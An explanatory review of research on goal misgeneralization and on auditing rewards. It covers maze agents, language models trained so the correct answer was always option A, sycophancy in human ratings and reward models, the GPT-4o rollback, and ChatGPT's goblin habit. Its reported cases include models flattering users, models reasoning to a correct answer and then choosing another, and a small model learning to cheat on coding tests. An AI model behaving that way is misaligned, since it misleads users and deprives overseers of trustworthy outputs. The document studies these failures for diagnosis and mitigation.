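Langosco and colleagues did not test shares below 2 percent. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* gives a theoretical reason to expect trouble when distinguishing levels are rare. Suppose the best possible score on every level is between 0 and 1, and a share α of the training levels separates the true goal from a proxy. An agent that pursues the proxy perfectly loses at most 1 on those levels and nothing on the others, so its average score is at most α below the best. Training never finds the exact best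 policy, and if it can stop at any policy within ε of the best average score, and α is no larger than ε, it can stop at one that pursues the proxy. The theorem proves only that this outcome is possible, and whether it occurs depends on the learner's inductive biases.

The researchers then trained agents on three maze games, varying the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. In Cheese in the Corner, the proxy goal is to reach the corner where the cheese usually lies. In Cheese on a Dish, it is to reach a dish that usually holds the cheese. In Keys and Chests, only opening a chest earns reward, but keys are usually so scarce that collecting every key is a good strategy. In two of the games, ordinary training on randomly drawn levels produced the wrong goal until about 10 percent of levels were distinguishing.

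| Experiment | Training that separated the two goals | Result of ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues | None | Agents ran to the end |
| CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues | 2 percent of levels | Far fewer failures |
| CoinRun, Shah and colleagues | Coin placed within the last 20 percent of the level | Agents went for the coin |
| Cheese in the Corner | Below about 10 percent of levels | Wrong goal |
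| Keys and Chests | Below about 10 percent of levels | Wrong goal |
| Cheese on a Dish | 1 percent of levels | Intended goal |

These thresholds matter for diagnosis. In Cheese in the Corner, adding distinguishing situations to 1 percent of training was too little to remove the bad behavior, even though the reward was correct. Researchers who tested for goal misgeneralization at only that share might wrongly blame the reward. A retraining test that widens the training distribution should therefore try several shares, including large ones, before anyone treats a persistent failure as a specification failure.

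One of the paper's regret-based methods stores high-regret levels and replays them, while a more advanced one also makes random edits to the stored levels. When the researchers gave the more advanced method the exact best score for each level, its agents learned the intended goal in all three games at every share they tested above zero. Without those scores, the method had to estimate them from the agent's past results. In Keys and Chests these estimates were poor, because agents rarely achieved a high score by chance on levels with few chests, and the method did worse than ordinary training.

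The methods also assume that developers can train on distinguishing levels and that the reward is right on them. The researchers acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in such corner cases. A method that seeks out rare levels would then train the agent on the faulty part of the reward more often.

### A language model that learned to answer A

Experiments on language models can follow the same plan. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, turned school math problems into four-option multiple-choice questions. They trained small and medium-sized models from three families, Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3, by reinforcement learning on 1,266 questions. In one version of the training, the right answer was always option A. The other version used the same questions, options and right answers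 but varied the right answer's position. Both versions rewarded models for choosing the correct option and using the required format, and every answer key was correct.

The researchers then tested the models on 135 new questions with shuffled answers. After training with varied answer positions, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model got about 67 percent right and chose A about 33 percent of the time. After training with the answer always at A, it chose A about 99 percent of the time and got about 26 percent right, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. The training data differed only in the position of the right answer, so that must have caused the difference in results.

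Some models had clearly kept their mathematical ability. One correctly worked out that one juice box cost 2 dollars more than another, which was option D, and then chose A. The researchers counted the questions on which a model reasoned its way to the right answer but chose a different one. For the Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters, a judge model put the rate at 66 percent after the biased training and 6 percent after the unbiased training. A stricter check, which only looked for the right number at the end of the reasoning, gave 19 percent and zero. The two measures give different sizes for the effect, but both distinguish a wrong choice from lost skill, much as the agent's ability to dodge monsters does in CoinRun.

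The habit sometimes carried over to other subjects. On 50 general knowledge and logic questions, the biased 1.5-billion-parameter model chose A about 72 to 80 percent of the time, against 24 to 32 percent for the unbiased model. The researchers also asked it to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work. It chose killing in 84 percent of 50 samples when that was option A and in none when it was option B. The unbiased model chose killing at most 4 percent of the time. Swapping the options created a distinguishing situation, which showed that the model had learned to prefer a position rather than violence. The test used only one prompt, though, and the larger models hardly ever chose the harmful option.

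On the math questions, the larger Qwen2.5 models kept high accuracy after the same biased training, but the accuracy of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters fell from 82 to 31 percent. Size alone doesn't explain which models learned the shortcut. The reward and the data were the same for all of them, so the differences must come from the models as they were before this training.

The researchers then gave the biased models 200 more training steps on questions with varied answer positions. Some models recovered almost fully, but two of the three 1.5-billion-parameter models still chose A on about 84 percent of the general questions. Retraining is a weaker test of cause than comparing the two original versions, because a habit can survive extra training even if the reward was always correct. The CoinRun researchers avoided this problem by training new agents from scratch.

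### What makes the CoinRun verdict so clear

Three features of CoinRun make a firm verdict possible. The first is that the reward is known exactly. Researchers can compute the reward for any action on any level, so they can be sure that it never favored running past a coin. Mishra and colleagues had the same advantage because each of their questions had one correct answer. When the reward comes from human raters or a reward model, it is uncertain in unusual situations.

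Retraining also took little compute. Langosco and colleagues needed about 30 GPU-hours per agent, or about 300 for ten new agents. A single large-scale reinforcement learning experiment needs far more, and repeating it with several different shares of distinguishing situations would multiply that amount.

Finally, the researchers knew to vary the coin's position because they had fixed it themselves, which made it the likely proxy. They needed to know which feature of training had stayed constant, but not the exact rival goal, because moving the coin separates reaching it from both "move right" and "reach the wall". In the language-model experiment, the researchers had also built in the shortcut. In an ordinary training run, many features stay constant without anyone noticing, and there may be no obvious reason to vary one rather than another.

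Shah and colleagues did not build the colored spheres case, and nobody designed the agent's habit of following its partner. But the rival goal was easy to recognize because the partner was visible on the screen and easy to replace.

### Is an ambiguous training set a specification failure?

Developers choose the training levels as well as the reward. If the coin is always at the end of the level during training, the agent has no evidence that the coin matters more than the end, so it is reasonable to ask whether the developers specified the task badly.

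Published descriptions draw the line between specification failure and goal misgeneralization in different places. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* attributes many specification failures to under-specification, but counts the goal in CoinRun as correctly specified because the agent gets reward if and only if it collects the coin. Shah and colleagues, and later Google DeepMind's safety plan, separate incorrect feedback from underspecified feedback. Mishra and colleagues call their reward correct for each example but underspecified for the model's overall behavior. They use "reward hacking" in their title but describe the failure as goal misgeneralization in the text.

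CoinRun is not a specification failure if that term means that the specification favored the unwanted behavior. The specification was incomplete, since an agent pursuing the coin and an agent pursuing the end of the level earned the same reward on the original levels. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the learning process determined which goal the agent learned, since networks tend to learn proxies that are simpler or more common than the intended goal. The different results for language models on identical data support this explanation.

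There is also a practical reason to keep the categories apart. If every gap in the training set counted as a specification failure, almost nothing would count as goal misgeneralization, as with Wentworth's definition. It is somewhat reasonable to call a gap a specification failure when it is easy to see. Anyone who counted the coin positions or the correct letters would have found the problem before training, and the designers made a mistake by leaving it there. But the fix is to change the training situations, since auditing the reward would reveal nothing to correct.

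In one experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials. The researchers write that this would be goal misgeneralization if the agent was meant to collect lines. But the training reward didn't settle whether color or shape mattered, and the designers had no reason to decide until they built the test. Until someone decides which object the agent should prefer, its choice is neither a specification failure nor goal misgeneralization.

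## Harmful and flattering answers: auditing human ratings and reward models

A chatbot's reward usually depends on human ratings, so unlike in CoinRun, there is no exact rule to check. To learn whether training favored a bad answer, researchers have to work out what the raters chose and what the reward model learned from those choices. They have done this mainly for detailed help with harmful requests and for sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear.

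### InstructGPT and the shoplifting question

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, from GPT-3. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers for supervised fine-tuning and ranked batches of four to nine model outputs to provide data for the reward model. The researchers wanted the model to be helpful, honest and harmless. But when asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, InstructGPT recommended using poorly monitored corners, switching bar codes and bribing the staff.

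Shah and colleagues list this only as a possible example of goal misgeneralization. They speculate that most of the fine-tuning used harmless questions, on which "give an informative answer" and "give an informative answer unless it would do harm" earn the same reward. The model would then have applied the simpler goal to harmful questions.

However, Ouyang and colleagues had told their raters to put helpfulness first during training, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because those were what the researchers really cared about. So the written instructions for the training reward R differed from the intended reward R\*. The researchers chose this knowingly, since teaching a model when to refuse required difficult design decisions that they left for later. If the raters followed their training instructions, they would have scored the shoplifting advice well,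 which would make this a specification failure.

The instructions don't show how the raters rated the answers. An InstructGPT researcher guessed, in correspondence with Shah and colleagues, that the rewards for informative answers to harmful questions were quite noisy, because some raters preferred such answers and others didn't. Shah and colleagues concluded that the case was still unclear. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) includes the case as a speculative example of goal misgeneralization.

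One proposed test is to ask what the raters would have done if the model had politely declined. If they would have preferred the refusal, the feedback was right and the model misgeneralized. If they would have preferred the shoplifting advice, the feedback was wrong. Let p be the share of raters who prefer the harmful answer. A reward model of this kind learns a difference in score equal to the log odds of that preference:

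r(harmful answer) − r(refusal) = ln(p / (1 − p))

If 70 percent of raters prefer the harmful answer, the difference in reward is about 0.85 in its favor. If raters split evenly, the difference is zero and the reward favors neither answer. The model's behavior on harmful questions then depends on the pretraining prior or on what it learned from innocent questions. An even split therefore makes the test inconclusive, and a slight majority provides only weak evidence.

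Noise also makes the actual reward differ from the raters' average opinion. InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other about 73 percent of the time, and to save money, most comparisons were labeled by just one contractor each. Suppose raters were evenly split between harmful answers and refusals, and the training data contained 20 comparisons between the two. About half the time, the votes would split 12 to 8 or more unevenly by chance, and the reward model would learn to favor the side with more votes. The raters could also rank only what the model produced. If it rarely refused, they saw few refusals, and the reward model had little data for scoring them.

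Ouyang and colleagues suggested causes for two milder faults in InstructGPT, but did not test them by retraining. The model hedged too much, for example by answering that nobody could accurately predict what a high-speed cannonball would do to a pumpkin. They suspected that this came partly from their instruction to reward humility about uncertain claims, which would make it a specification failure. The model also accepted false premises, for example by generating theories about why people need to eat socks after meditating. They suspected that too few training prompts had contained false premises, which would make this a failure to generalize.

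### How flattery fared with raters in 2023

In a larger audit, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied sycophancy. They first showed that five assistants of the time, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, adjusted their answers to please users. When a user questioned an answer and asked "Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of questions. Developers had trained all five assistants with human feedback, so the researchers examined whether that feedback favored sycophancy.

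They took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which people had picked the more helpful answer in each pair. They asked GPT-4 to compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. They then fitted a formula that predicts the human choice:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is +1, −1 or 0, depending on whether answer A has more of the feature, answer B does, or neither does. Each α is a fitted weight, and σ turns the sum into a probability. The formula predicted the human choice for 71.3 percent of the pairs held back from the fitting. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, was correct about 72 percent of the time.

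All else equal, a single feature changed by at most about 6 percentage points the probability that an answer was preferred. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently one of the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthful answers were also more likely to be preferred.

This formula doesn't distinguish between agreeing with a user who is right and agreeing with one who is wrong. To study mistaken users, the researchers collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. They compared three kinds of reply: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a convincing reply that agreed with the user. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the agreeing reply above the bare correction 95 percent of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the agreeing reply, but on the hardest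 misconceptions it scored the agreeing reply higher 45 percent of the time.

Crowd-workers who compared replies agreeing with a misconception to replies correcting it with an explanation also tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They had no internet access and did not hold the misconceptions themselves. The test therefore measures whether people can spot a well-argued falsehood, not how much users enjoy hearing that they were right.

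The 95 percent figure needs some caution because the replies differed in much more than flattery. The researchers picked each agreeing reply as the best of 4,096 attempts, as scored by the reward model used to train another Anthropic model, while people wrote the bare corrections, which gave no supporting detail.

### Agreement that was appropriate

An answer that agrees with the user can deserve a high rating, because the user is sometimes right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, accounted for this when they audited three datasets at Meta: HH-RLHF; votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare models; and Community Alignment, a set of comparisons from people in five countries. A language model first judged whether the user's claim was valid, then graded each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit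 validation. It matched the majority of human labels on 92 percent of the 299 examples checked.

For each dataset, the researchers calculated how often the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one, and subtracted how often it was less agreeable.

| Dataset | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap | Gap on valid factual claims | Gap on invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
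|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate, which undermines the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter. That conclusion fits HH-RLHF and Community Alignment better than Chatbot Arena. In Chatbot Arena, the preference for agreement was larger when users made invalid claims about morals or relationships than when they stated valid facts, and it roughly doubled from low-stakes to high-stakes claims.

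Even appropriate ratings could produce sycophancy. If most users in the data are right, a model that always agrees earns nearly the same reward as one that agrees only with correct users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that such ratings may reward validation for the right reason and still teach the model a broader link between agreement and reward. This would be goal misgeneralization. A few bad ratings in the same dataset could also reward flattery directly.

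A weak preference in the data can also have a large effect on a model. Developers usually penalize a model for drifting away from its starting behavior, with a strength β. In theory, the best policy under that penalty is

π\*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

where π₀ is the starting model and r is the reward for answer y to prompt x. A feature that raises the chance of winning a comparison from 50 to 56 percent is worth about 0.24 in reward. If β is 1, this multiplies the odds of an answer with the feature by about 1.3. If β is 0.1, it multiplies them by about 11. The size of a gap in the ratings therefore can't predict how sycophantic the model will become.

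### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the release on April 25, and by Sunday, April 27, it could see that the behavior was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

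In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025) gave more detail. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change was an extra reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also believed that user feedback had probably amplified the shift, because such feedback can favor agreeable answers.

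Changing the weights on reward signals can make the total reward favor flattery even if no individual signal changes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary signal scores a flattering answer 0.3 below an honest one and the thumbs signal scores it 0.5 above. If the thumbs signal has 30 percent of the total weight, the flattering answer scores 0.06 lower overall. At 40 percent, it scores 0.02 higher. The audit has to use the weighted total, because the primary signal alone would still score the honest answer higher.

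OpenAI's tests missed the problem partly because it had no deployment test for sycophancy. Its other behavioral tests generally had good results. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it. OpenAI evaluates such trials using thumbs-up rates, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. It is hard to catch a model that has learned to win approval with a trial that measures approval, especially if the same kind of approval was part of the model's reward.

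The rollback was a natural experiment in which users got the new version and then the old one again within days. It is good evidence that something in the update caused the change, since the same people were using the same product throughout. It can't show which part was responsible, because OpenAI removed every change at once. To separate the effects of even three changes and their combinations, OpenAI would need to train and compare eight models, and its posts report no such comparison.

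The new system prompt had already reduced much of the problem before the rollback, so improvements over those days had two causes. OpenAI published no sycophancy scores for either version. It described its account as an early assessment and said that each change "may have played a part". A specification failure is the most likely explanation, given the new reward signal and its known weakness, but the rollback alone doesn't prove it.

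### Changing one feature at a time

A reward audit is more informative if the two answers differ in only one feature. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) built such pairs for length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite an answer with more of the chosen feature, then rewrite the result to remove that feature. Rewriting can also change other things, such as tone, so they compared the two rewritten versions, which had both been through the process, and left out the original.

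They gave the pairs to four reward models and calculated a skew rate, the share of pairs in which the reward model gave the higher score to the version with more of the feature. Three people also judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and their majority vote counted as the human preference. The miscalibration rate is the share of pairs on which the reward model and that majority disagreed.

A reward model can have the same skew as people and still disagree with them on every pair. This happens if people prefer the flattering version in 50 of 100 pairs and the model prefers it only in the other 50, so that both have a skew of 50 percent. The real reward models favored sycophantic answers about as often as people did but were substantially miscalibrated, so they disagreed with people more than their skew suggests.

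The models preferred lists most strongly, with a skew of 89.5 percent, but the miscalibration rate for lists was only about 15 percent because people liked them too. Miscalibration exceeded 50 percent for vagueness and jargon. On average across the features, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4 percent of pairs. A model's strong preference for a feature is therefore an error only if the people whose judgment counts don't share it.

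The researchers also asked three commercial language models to judge the pairs directly, as many developers now do in place of human raters. These judges preferred the sycophantic version about 75 to 85 percent of the time, while people preferred it about 50 percent of the time. A developer who uses such a judge may therefore reward flattery that human raters would not have.

To find where the reward models' biases came from, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 examples from their training data. When only one of the two answers used a list, people had chosen it 65.5 percent of the time. When only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4 percent of the time. The researchers then trained the reward models further on pairs that marked the exaggerated version as worse, which reduced average miscalibration from 39.4 to 32.5 percent and left performance on a standard test of reward models about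 the same.

Researchers can also keep the answer fixed and change the prompt. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) tested a reward model on identical answers to prompts that differed only in a demographic detail. The model gave higher rewards when the prompt described someone white or male. The size of this bonus depended on which version of the prompt had produced the answer, so it could change how answers to the same prompt rank against each other. A bonus that was the same for every answer to a prompt would matter little in reinforcement learning that compares those answers.

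All these tests require someone to name the suspicious feature in advance. *BiasReducer* (2026) tests seven predefined attributes, mostly with rewrites that raise or lower each one. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a method that proposes the features itself. It starts with 50 pairs of answers that the reward model has scored and generates possible reasons for each score. It keeps a reason only if the reward model disagreed with the human choice and the score changed as expected when the researchers altered the answers in both directions. This reduces the risk of accepting an explanation just because it sounds plausible.

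### Finding out what preference data teaches

Some developers train directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, most commonly with direct preference optimization (DPO), and use no separate reward model. The dataset then takes the place of the reward, so researchers have to audit the pairs themselves.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, did this for Dolci, an open dataset, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a network's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognizable concepts such as refusing a request or discussing religion. The audit had five steps:

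1. They ran the tool on the preferred and rejected answers and recorded which features appeared in each.
2. They grouped features that tend to appear together, so that one group would represent a broader behavior.
3. They sorted the answer pairs by topic, without looking at which answer people had preferred.
4. For each topic, they measured how much more often a feature group appeared in preferred answers than in rejected ones, and subtracted the same figure for all other topics. This step matters because preferred answers may be longer and show more of almost every feature.
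5. They kept results that pointed the same way in both halves of the data, and had a language model describe each group in words.

This gave them a list of predictions about what training would teach. They then trained the model on Dolci and compared its answers before and after. The predictions explained about 90 percent of the variation in how much the feature groups changed (R² = 0.9). In a second version of the audit, which looked for habits tied to particular kinds of prompt, R² was 0.58. The researchers expected it to be lower, since many of these kinds of prompt made up only about 0.1 percent of the data. They measured both results on prompts from Dolci, so the results show how well the audit predicts behavior on the training distribution but not how the model generalizes beyond it.

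The audit found pairs that trained the model to comply with unsafe requests, and the trained model did worse on standard tests of resistance to such requests. Shah and colleagues had no comparable evidence about individual ratings for InstructGPT. The audit also found pairs that favored flattering answers to speculative physics questions, and others that favored adding links on sensitive topics. The model added more of these links after training, and almost all of them were invented.

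Bhalla and colleagues also tried to stop the model from learning these habits. One method, reward shaping, subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the unwanted concept appears:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ · s(x, y)

Here s measures how strongly the answer expresses the concept, and λ sets the size of the penalty. By using the penalty to favor refusals, they raised refusals of harmful requests fairly consistently in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For the habits tied to particular prompts, their best methods reduced the behavior on average, but the reduction was statistically significant only for the invented links. OpenAI had an easier target when it removed the reward signal that favored talk of goblins, because a few specific words made the habit easy to detect.

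### From a favored behavior to its cause

An audit can show that the reward favored a behavior, but that doesn't prove that the reward caused it, because the model may already have had the habit. Sharma and colleagues measured sycophancy throughout Claude 2's reinforcement learning and found it present at the start, which suggests that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning contributed. Some forms then increased. They argued that a reward model strongly opposed to sycophancy would have trained it out, which did not happen. But a reward model can fail to remove a habit that it didn't create.

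Bhalla and colleagues found the same problem three years later. Their model already scored high on general tests of sycophancy before it saw any preference data, and training on Dolci changed the scores only slightly. When they increased the penalty on sycophancy, the scores returned to about their earlier level and stayed there, even when the penalty was large enough to hurt the model's accuracy on other tasks. They also removed examples of questionable fan fiction from the preference data, but the trained model still produced more of it. They then found many more such examples in the supervised fine-tuning data, which an audit of the preference data alone would have missed.

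The effect of a reward also depends on how developers optimize for it. Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model in two ways. When they generated up to 32 answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one, the answers became less likely to repeat a user's mistakes. Full reinforcement learning made the model more likely to repeat them. The starting models and prompts also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method, but it does show that an audit of the reward model could not have predicted even the direction of the change.

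Counterfactual retraining addresses these problems more directly, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues tried it on a small scale. They derived 3,602 values, such as empathy and social harmony, from a catalog of real conversations with AI models, and selected 20 that were likely to make an automated judge favor sycophantic answers. They then trained one copy of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with grading instructions that emphasized a value and another with instructions that suppressed it. After 1,000 steps, the models trained with emphasis agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than those trained with suppression.

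Since only the grading instructions differed within each pair, they must have caused the gap. But the researchers chose values that were likely to have this effect, and values picked at random sometimes raised sycophancy and sometimes lowered it. The experiment shows that a grader can cause sycophancy, but not that one did so in any released model.

Some inappropriate agreement also depends on what a model reads while it is in use. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a profile of the user just before the question, without further training, inappropriate agreement rose by 6.97 percentage points. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad increase. Investigators therefore have to compare models under the same prompts, profiles and memory settings before attributing sycophancy to the reward.

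## ChatGPT's goblins: tracing a habit to one reward signal

When the GPT-4o update made ChatGPT flatter its users, OpenAI named a reward signal as a likely cause but published no scores from it. A year later, in April 2026, the company published an audit of another habit. Its models had begun to use goblins, gremlins and other creatures as metaphors, whatever the subject. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) lists phrases that users reported, including "sensible little goblin" and "because ovens are filthy little goblins."

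### From a complaint to a cluster

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking for specific verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to check for those words too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. The company didn't find this very alarming at the time.

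The habit was probably older than GPT-5.1. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, some users had noticed it for at least a year by the time OpenAI explained it, and OpenAI acknowledges that it may have started earlier. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen outputs a model already produces, so the reward signal OpenAI found can explain why the model mentioned goblins more often, but not why it first mentioned them.

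GPT-5.4 brought a bigger increase in early 2026, and a second investigation found where the words were concentrated. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the one called Nerdy ran on a system prompt that asked for an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" who undercuts pretension with playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5 percent of all ChatGPT responses and 66.7 percent of all mentions of "goblin". Dividing each group's share of mentions by its share of responses gives its rate relative to the average:

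Nerdy: 66.7 / 2.5 = 26.7

All other responses: 33.3 / 97.5 = 0.342

Ratio: 26.7 / 0.342 ≈ 78

On average, Nerdy responses therefore contained about 78 times as many goblin mentions as other responses. OpenAI didn't publish the underlying rates. As a hypothetical example, if a million responses contained 3,000 mentions, there would be 8 per 100 Nerdy responses and about 0.1 per 100 others.

The clustering is not very strong evidence against a broad internet trend, though OpenAI reasoned that such a trend would have spread more evenly. A prompt that asks for nerdy, playful language would bring out whatever playful words were in fashion, even if no reward had favored them. People who choose such a personality may also ask more about fantasy games. The clustering showed investigators where to look, but they still had to check what the training had rewarded.

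### The audit of the training outputs

OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs from the same task that contained neither. The reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2 percent of the audited datasets, it tended to give higher scores to the outputs with either word.

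OpenAI doesn't report how many datasets there were or how large the advantage was. A figure of 76.2 percent requires at least 21 datasets, with the signal favoring the creature words in 16 of them. If each dataset had been equally likely to go either way, independently of the others, 16 or more of 21 would favor the creature words about 1.3 percent of the time. Comparing many signals makes such a chance result more likely, but the clustering had already pointed to the Nerdy training before the audit began.

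Even a slight reward advantage could have been enough to make a rare word common. In the simplified model used earlier for invented references, a reward difference of 0.05 multiplies the odds of the favored output by about 1.05 each round. After 100 rounds, the odds are about 148 times their starting value, so a word that began in 1 of every 1,000 answers would appear in about 13 percent of them.

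The audit compared outputs for the same task, but these can differ in many ways. An answer with a goblin was probably more playful throughout, and the signal was meant to reward playfulness. So OpenAI can't tell from this comparison whether the grader favored the creature words themselves or the style that came with them. Bharadwaj and colleagues dealt with this problem by rewriting each answer so that only one feature changed.

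Whether the grader favored the word itself or a general style makes little difference to training, because reinforcement learning strengthens everything in a high-scoring output. But it matters for the repair. If the grader favored a general style, it would still reward that style after the word was removed. Bogdanovici predicts in *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture* that a model without goblins will find another stylistic marker. OpenAI did find other tic words when it looked further (raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons), though most uses of "frog" turned out to be legitimate.

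It is also unclear whether people or a model gave the scores. Mother Jones attributes the high scores to human evaluators, but OpenAI refers only to a reward signal. If people gave the scores, better instructions might fix the problem, but a model grader could have had a bias that no person shared.

### Goblins without the Nerdy prompt

The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so it couldn't directly explain goblins in other conversations. OpenAI therefore tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without the prompt. As mentions increased under the Nerdy prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without it. The company concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training.

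This finding is compatible with the clustering because the habit grew proportionally in Nerdy and ordinary answers. If goblins rise from 2 to 8 per 100 Nerdy answers and from 0.025 to 0.1 per 100 ordinary ones, both rates quadruple, and the Nerdy rate is still 80 times the ordinary one. One would expect this pattern if training had made the word more likely by a similar factor everywhere, on top of whatever difference the prompt makes.

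However, the same pattern would appear if something else in training, such as a different reward signal or a batch of goblin-heavy examples, had made the word more frequent under all prompts at once. OpenAI's audit makes another reward signal less likely, since only the Nerdy one stood out. OpenAI could have settled the question by training without the Nerdy signal and checking whether ordinary answers still mentioned goblins unusually often.

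Habits that a model learns under one prompt don't always spread to others. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test of this on small open models, inspired by the goblin case. They had a model answer thousands of ordinary user requests, always including a goblin, and fine-tuned models on those answers under a fixed system prompt. They then counted goblins under that prompt and under others. In one experiment, they first gave some models goblin training with no system prompt. The table gives average rates for three training prompts.

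| Goblin training | Answers with goblins, same system prompt | Answers with goblins, other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Under one system prompt | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| With no system prompt | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| With no system prompt, then under one | 72.8% | 68.0% |

A habit taught only under a specific system prompt hardly spread to other prompts. When the model had already learned the habit in its default voice, the same training raised the habit's rate under other prompts from 46.4 to 68.0 percent. Zhao and colleagues explain this with a default persona, the ordinary helpful assistant, which influences the model's behavior under every prompt. In their account, training under a prompt that evokes a similar persona changes this shared part, so the habit spreads widely, while training under a more distant persona mostly changes what is specific to that persona.

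To test the idea, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activity from its default state before any fine-tuning. Across 120 fine-tuned models, covering four habits and 15 prompts, habits taught under more distant prompts tended to stay narrower. The correlation between distance and narrowness averaged 0.72 for one model family and 0.59 for the other.

The order of events at OpenAI fits the last row of the table fairly well. Goblins had probably entered ChatGPT's ordinary answers before the Nerdy reward had its full effect, so the reward would have strengthened a habit that the default persona already had. But Zhao and colleagues included the opening line of the Nerdy prompt among the prompts they tested, and the goblin habit stayed unusually confined to answers given under that line. The rate was 61.9 percentage points higher there than elsewhere. When they first trained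 the model to answer under that line just as it would by default, the gap was still 51.3 points.

Their experiment can't confirm or refute OpenAI's account of the transfer, because their models were small and learned from examples that always contained a goblin, while ChatGPT learned from rewards that gave goblins some advantage. In a separate experiment that did use rewards, Zhao and colleagues trained a small model on coding problems under one prompt, and it learned to cheat. It then cheated in 42 to 55 percent of its answers under that prompt and three others, one of which forbade cheating. A reward applied under one prompt can therefore change behavior under others, as OpenAI believes happened with the goblins.

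### The model's own outputs as teaching material

OpenAI suggests a feedback loop. Training rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded outputs mention goblins, so the model mentions them more often. Developers then use some of its outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which strengthens the habit. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin".

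Training a model on its own outputs doesn't necessarily strengthen its habits. If the examples are a fair sample of what it already writes, it should mention goblins about as often as before. The habit grows only if the sample is skewed toward goblins, which can happen when developers keep the highest-scoring outputs and the grader favors goblins.

Developers may also strip the Nerdy prompt from the examples, which teaches the model to use goblins in ordinary answers. If the prompt stays, the model can learn that goblins belong with it. If OpenAI had reused outputs in the same proportions as its live traffic and dropped the prompts, the goblin rate in ordinary answers would have moved toward the overall average, which was about 2.9 times their previous rate (1 / 0.342). OpenAI doesn't say how it selected the examples or whether it kept the prompts.

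These two ways of spreading would affect the rates in Nerdy and ordinary answers differently. Transfer during reinforcement learning raised both rates by about the same factor, so the ratio between them stayed about the same. Copying without prompts would raise the rate in ordinary answers much more, so the ratio would fall. Researchers could check for this in later models by comparing answers given under the old Nerdy prompt with ordinary ones.

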